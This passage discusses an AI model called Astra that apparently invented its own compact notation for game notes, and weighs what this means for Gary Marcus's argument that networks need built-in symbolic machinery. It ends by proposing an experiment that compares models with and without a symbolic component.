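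Astra used symbols of a kind, because it invented a compact notation for its notes. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays.

Marcus's 2020 paper distinguishes networks that manipulate symbols from networks that don't, and allows for hybrids of the two. Astra's notes are evidence that symbols are useful for reasoning, as Marcus has long argued. The evidence of symbol-like structure inside smaller language models also supports him. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built the notation into Astra. The strong thesis requires that someone supply the machinery for using symbols, and a network doesn't need that if it can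 learn to use them from training.

Marcus says the key open question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. Those failures would support the strong thesis only if adding a symbolic part fixed them. The most useful experiment would therefore test successive models on the same open-ended tasks, with and without a symbolic part, at equal cost.
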